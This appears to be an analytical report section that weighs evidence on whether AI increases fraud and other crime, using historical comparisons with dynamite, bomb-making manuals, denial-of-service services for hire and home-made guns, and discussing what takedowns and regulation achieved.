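In the FBI's figures for 2025, about 22,000 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly 4% of the total. This is a poor estimate of AI's contribution, and it could be too low or too high. Victims usually can't tell whether software wrote a message, so most uses of AI go unrecorded. In other cases, the swindler used AI but might have succeeded with an ordinary letter or phone call, so AI might not have added to the loss.

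Britain had access to the same chatbots, but its losses did not follow the American pattern. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded about £1.17 billion stolen through payment fraud in both 2023 and 2024. The two countries count different things, however. British banks were also working hard to block fraudulent payments, so losses could have stayed flat even if AI made swindlers more productive.

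The Safety Report's judgement is well supported for sexual images, because the Grok counts show both how easy they are to make and the scale of the abuse. For fraud, the experiments support the claim that AI makes deceptive content cheaper to produce, as do the crime forums where offenders automate romance scams and spam. The loss figures don't show whether victims have lost more money as a result. Banks and police could help answer that question by checking a random sample of fraud cases for AI-made messages, voices and images, and comparing victims' losses in the cases that used them with losses in similar cases that didn't.

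## Earlier technologies that made harm easier

ChatGPT is only four years old, so nobody can yet say how AI will affect crime over twenty years. Some earlier technologies that made harm easier have a longer record. Dynamite, bomb-making manuals, hacking services and home-made guns each lowered a different barrier, and researchers or officials counted at least part of what followed. The counts are patchy, and only those for hacking services come close to experimental evidence.

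### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 and sold it for mining and construction, but political groups soon used it in bombings. Factories did the difficult and dangerous work of making the explosive, so buyers didn't need a chemist's skill. This mainly helped small groups that had no access to a state's weapons.

In *Power to the People*, the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin (2020) uses dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle to explain which inventions violent groups adopt. According to a description of the book from Air University Press, these inventions are accessible, cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and no longer cutting-edge. Armies usually have better technology, but far more people can get these inventions. Cronin contrasts such "open" technological revolutions with "closed" ones, in which social, political or economic forces restrict access, according to a review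 in Small Wars Journal.

Her data on dynamite suggest that supply mattered. According to War on the Rocks, the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives, and attacks spread as production did. But a circle with a 150-mile radius covers about 70,000 square miles, more than the area of England, so many people would have lived that close to a factory anyway. Factories probably also stood near mines and industrial cities, where political conflict was sharper and newspapers were more likely to report a bombing. A fairer test would compare the share of bombings near factories with the share of the population, or of other political violence, in the same areas.

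Glazzard and colleagues find the same preference for cheap, simple tools reassuring. Cronin worries that these tools are becoming more lethal and thinks governments are failing to stop their spread. Her concern about mature technology is especially relevant to AI. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months in cybersecurity, so a group that waits for a technology to become common would not have to wait long.

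Governments eventually made bombings somewhat harder again by controlling explosives. In 1883, during a bombing campaign by Irish republicans, Britain made it a crime to possess explosives in suspicious circumstances. Bombing campaigns also end when a movement wins, loses or splits, so it is hard to say how much the controls helped to end them.

### Instructions in print and online

Bomb-making manuals made it easier to learn how to build a bomb, but readers still had to do the work themselves. After the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, American senators considered how to stop the manuals from spreading. The law professor Frank Tuerkheimer told them that a ban on internet postings would be futile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hate Speech on Internet Called Protected by Constitution*. In an early version of the argument about baselines, he said he thought terrorists would avoid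 the internet, where somebody might trace them, and go to a library instead.

At the request of Congress, the US Department of Justice (1997) studied the availability of bombmaking instructions. It found at least 50 publications on bombmaking in the Library of Congress and more than 110 texts on a single website. In at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996, investigators recovered instructions that suspects had obtained from the internet. Bombings in the United States increased almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the Department had "no empirical data" on how much of the increase, if any, came from easier access to instructions.

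The internet probably does not explain most of that increase, because few Americans were online before the mid-1990s. Printed manuals could have contributed more, although popular ones had been on sale since the early 1970s. The 30 bombings are also hard to interpret, because a suspect may own a manual without using it and there is no comparison group of bombers without manuals.

Some of the people harmed were the readers themselves. In August 1996, two boys aged 11 and 14 were badly hurt while following instructions from the internet. Readers could ask for help in online newsgroups, but when one member complained that he had nearly lost his arms following a recipe, he was mocked. A chatbot without safeguards would probably have tried to find his mistake.

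Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, disputes the common belief that terrorists can train themselves online. He distinguishes abstract technical knowledge, which a text can convey, from practical knowledge, which people gain by experience, and argues that attackers cannot reliably learn what they need from online material. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley later made a similar argument about tacit knowledge in biological weapons programmes.

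*Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers*, by Gill, Corner and colleagues, provides some figures for judging this argument. It covers 223 terrorists who were convicted in British courts or died carrying out an attack in Britain. The cases run from 1990 to 2014 and exclude Irish republicans.

| What the offender did | Share of the 223 |
|---|---|
| Learned online about some part of the planned activity | 54% |
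| Prepared for an attack with online resources | 32% |
| Chose violence after seeing something online | 14% |
| Got past an obstacle in planning an attack with online help | 10% |

The last row, which represents about 22 people, comes closest to measuring uplift. If all of them belonged to the half of the sample whose convictions involved a planned attack, the internet helped about one in five of those planners get past an obstacle. Some of them might have found another way without it.

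These percentages are probably too low, because Gill and colleagues treated an activity as absent whenever their sources, mostly press reports, didn't mention it. Among cases since 2012, 76% had learned online. But internet use was also growing among everyone else, and the yearly number of offenders had not risen substantially. This suggests that the internet changed how terrorists prepared more than how many there were. However, the data don't include most of the wave of Islamic State cases that began in 2014.

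Tuerkheimer was evidently wrong to expect terrorists to stay off the internet, though he may have been right about the most careful ones, who are less likely to appear in a sample of convicted offenders.

People who learned online had 4.4 times the odds of having met others who shared their views, compared with people who hadn't learned online. This fits Kenney's view that the internet did not replace contact and practice, but it doesn't prove that either was necessary, since a determined plotter may use every source available. Gill and colleagues contradict themselves on whether lone attackers or members of cells were more likely to learn online, so their study can't settle whether the internet took the place of accomplices, which is one fear about chatbots.

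Congress later made it a crime to teach bomb-making if the teacher intends the lesson to be used in a violent federal crime or knows that the student intends to use it in one. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that the law took three Congresses to pass, partly because of free-speech concerns. The law left ordinary publication legal, so it did little to make the knowledge harder to find.

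### Crime as a service

Computer crime moved from instructions to tools and then to finished services. According to Hughes and colleagues, small numbers of skilled people built their own hacking tools in the 1980s and early 1990s. Beginners then started to use other people's tools, often with little idea of how they worked. The tools were hard to operate, so a trade in customer support grew up, and producers found it more profitable to sell the two together as a service. Since the 2000s, separate groups have specialised in different stages of a crime.

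One such service sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Aftermath* that subscriptions start at a few dollars a month and that about $20 buys unlimited use. Customers need little technical skill. Some are teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam or knock an opponent out of a game, and many wrongly believe the attacks are legal. Most attacks last only five to ten minutes, though some do serious damage.

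These services therefore let people with an ordinary grudge and a little money launch an attack, and the number of attacks grew quickly. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues counted attacks through decoy computers that the attackers unwittingly used. In their model, the underlying number grew by about 1% a week between June 2016 and April 2019, or roughly two-thirds a year. Not all of these attacks came from paid services, which had also existed before 2016, so the growth doesn't measure the effect of introducing the services.

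Attempts to close the services provide better evidence, because researchers had weekly counts from before and after each one.

| Date | What happened | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A large hacking forum closed its market for attacks | Down 30% | 13 weeks |
| April 2018 | Police closed one large service and arrested its alleged administrators | Down 21% | 3 weeks |
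| December 2018 | The FBI seized 15 web addresses and announced three arrests | Down 32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022 | The FBI seized 49 web addresses | Down 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| May 2023 | Police seized 13 more | No clear effect | None |

Collier and colleagues studied the first three events, and Vu and colleagues the last two. Both teams used the trend and the time of year to estimate how many attacks to expect, then measured how far the actual number fell below that. Collier and colleagues looked for unusual dips first and then for events that matched them, so some apparent effects could be coincidences. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the closure of April 2018, attacks fell in the United States, France, Germany and Poland, but more than doubled for four weeks in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation. The researchers think this was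 revenge.

Vu and colleagues warn that attacks often dip around Christmas, so the closures of December 2022 may have achieved less than the table suggests. Even taken at face value, the effects were modest, since a 32% fall that lasts ten weeks prevents about 6% of a year's attacks.

More than half of the services that police closed in December 2022 came back, typically within a day. The returning services attracted 80–90% fewer visits, but the total number of attacks soon recovered. The two largest services, which accounted for over half of the attacks that such services reported, had survived, and new small ones appeared. Customers evidently still wanted attacks and bought them elsewhere. The closures persuaded some operators to give up, and forum members became more worried about arrest.

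Britain's National Crime Agency tried a much cheaper measure aimed at the customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, it spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts warning people who searched for these services that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American ones grew faster than before. Collier and colleagues describe the effect as lasting, but Vu and colleagues consider it short-lived, and growth resumed in August 2018. The adverts did not make attacks any harder to buy, so their apparent success suggests that many customers had only a weak wish to do harm, and that a reminder of the risk was enough to stop some of them.

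Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, reports that American authorities have seized more than 100 web addresses and charged 12 people over eight years. In September 2026 they seized the site of a service after seizing another of its addresses in 2022. An international operation in April identified about 75,000 users, which would have been impossible with the readers of a printed manual.

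Woollacott (2026) reports in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* that the security company Link11 found 42% fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of 2026, but record intensity. The count doesn't show how much damage the strongest attacks did, so total harm could have risen or fallen. AI was becoming much better at hacking in the same months, so the fall in numbers is slight evidence that it had not caused a surge in this crime. One reason may be that people without any skill could already buy an attack for $20.

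### Home-made guns

American law has long allowed people to make a gun for their own use, but doing so used to take skill and equipment. Kits of parts reduced the work, and 3D printers can now make some components. Home-made guns generally have no serial number, and people can obtain them without a background check. The country already had hundreds of millions of guns, so kits and printers did more to reduce the risk that a seller would refuse or that police would trace the weapon than to make guns easier to find. People who could not legally buy a gun were the most likely to benefit.

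The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) collects reports of the home-made guns that police recover. Its *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment* shows that the number reported each year rose by almost 1,600% between 2017 and 2023. The Smoking Gun's *New ATF Data Shows Surge in Ghost Guns Switches and Silencers* gives the totals for two periods.

| Period | Home-made guns recovered | Average per year |
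|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | 37,980 | About 7,600 |
| 2022–2023 | 54,722 | About 27,400 |

Some of the increase may come from police learning to recognise and report these guns. Lynch (2025), in *Number of ghost guns recovered at crime scenes has surged since 2017*, describes the total of 92,702 as "suspected" home-made guns. But better reporting alone is unlikely to explain a rise of this size.

The effect on violence is much less clear. Nearly 1,700 of the guns were linked to homicide-related cases, but the people who used them might have found another weapon. The US Department of Justice reports that police recovered and traced more than 828,000 pistols between 2019 and 2023. Even the seven-year total of home-made guns is about 11% of that number. FBI estimates show that murders fell in 2022 and 2023, when police were recovering home-made guns at the highest rate. The fall might have been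 steeper without those guns, but the national figures don't show a surge in killings following them.

In 2022 the government tried to restore the barrier with a rule that widened the legal definition of a gun's main parts and required licensed dealers to put serial numbers on home-made guns they took into stock. ATF developed the rule using its finding that the number of suspected home-made guns it traced rose by 1,000% between 2016 and 2021. The figures for 2022 and 2023 show no fall, but they are a poor test of the rule because they end little more than a year after it took effect. The rule was also under legal challenge until the Supreme Court upheld it in 2025, and guns that people had already made stayed in circulation. For guns with a known sale date, the median time between sale and recovery by police was 2.9 years in 2023. If police recover home-made guns after a similar delay, much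 of the rule's effect would not have appeared before 2025.

A government can regulate the companies that sell gun kits, but anyone can copy a design file for a 3D-printed gun without a seller's approval. ATF describes an investigation that found printed gun parts and a complete printed pistol, which its examiners confirmed was a working firearm. The national totals don't separate printed guns from those made with kits, so they don't show how much of the increase came from guns that a rule on sellers wouldn't have covered.

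### How AI compares

Like all four of these technologies, AI is cheap and reaches many people. But each of the four is a better guide to some AI products than to others.

| Precedent | Main barrier that fell | What pushed back | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | Materials and the skill to make them | Controls on explosives | An agent that supplies finished technical work |
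| Manuals | Knowledge | Very little | A chatbot that answers a single question |
| Attacks for hire | Skill and labour | Closures, for weeks at a time, and warnings | An agent without safeguards that someone rents out |
| Home-made guns | Background checks and tracing | A rule on parts, with no visible effect by 2023 | An open-weight model, in the case of printed guns |

Manuals are the most reassuring precedent, but they resemble AI least. A manual gives every reader the same text, while a chatbot can fit its answer to the reader's problem and reply when something goes wrong. If many plotters fail because of mistakes they could describe in words, anyone who judges by the history of manuals will underestimate what chatbots can do. If plotters fail because they lack nerve or, as Kenney's argument implies, practice, that history is a better guide. The laboratory trials with beginners suggest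 both kinds of failure are common.

AI also covers many subjects, so one model can help with the planning, the technical work and the messages to accomplices. Dynamite made one step of a bombing easier, but the bomber still had to choose a target, get there and escape. AI's combined effect could therefore be larger than that of a technology that removed one barrier completely.

Agents also do the work, and attacks for hire are the most worrying precedent for this. Once a service handled the technical side, people with weak motives and no skill bought attacks in large numbers. Most of these attacks did limited damage, partly because the services could do only one thing. An agent can adapt to its target, so someone with an equally weak motive could do more harm with one. This is a reason to worry more about agents than about chatbots, at least for crimes committed entirely on a computer.

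A company that hosts a model can read a request, refuse it, keep a record and close the account, none of which the publisher of a manual could do. The adverts in Britain suggest that even a mild obstacle can deter casual offenders, so refusals may prevent more harm than their failure against determined testers suggests. But when attack services were shut down, their customers found others, and AI users can also switch as long as one provider is careless. An open-weight model is as hard to recall as a book or a design file.

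AI is also changing faster than these technologies did. Recoveries of home-made guns grew 17-fold in six years, and regulators acted after five years. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete grows 17-fold in about 19 months. This measures what models can do, not how much crime occurs, and offenders may be slow to adopt new abilities. But a government that waits for several years of crime figures would be regulating models that people no longer use.

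### Why the past can mislead

People remember dynamite and ghost guns because criminals used them. Many other inventions could have helped criminals but attracted little interest from them, and nobody keeps a list of these. A history that includes only the notorious cases will make new technology look more dangerous than it usually is.

The historical record can also understate the danger, because people can study only the technologies that their society survived. A short run without a catastrophe is also weak evidence of safety. If four technologies had each carried an independent one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still have been about a two-in-three chance that none occurred.

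The damage from each of these technologies was also limited. Dynamite, a home-made gun or a flood of web traffic can't spread from one victim to the next, so society could absorb many attacks while it learned how to respond. That experience is much more relevant to AI-assisted fraud, hacking and small-scale violence than to a contagious disease, where one successful attack could kill more people than all the bombings in Cronin's data.

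Changes and gaps in measurement weaken both the alarming and the reassuring interpretations. Newspapers chose which bombings to report, police had to learn to recognise home-made guns, and decoy computers miss some kinds of attack. Most counts also began after the technology had spread, so they lack a true baseline. The strongest results come from the closures of attack services. They show what happened when an easy means of attack was unavailable for a few weeks, but they can't show how much crime there would have been if nobody had ever offered it.
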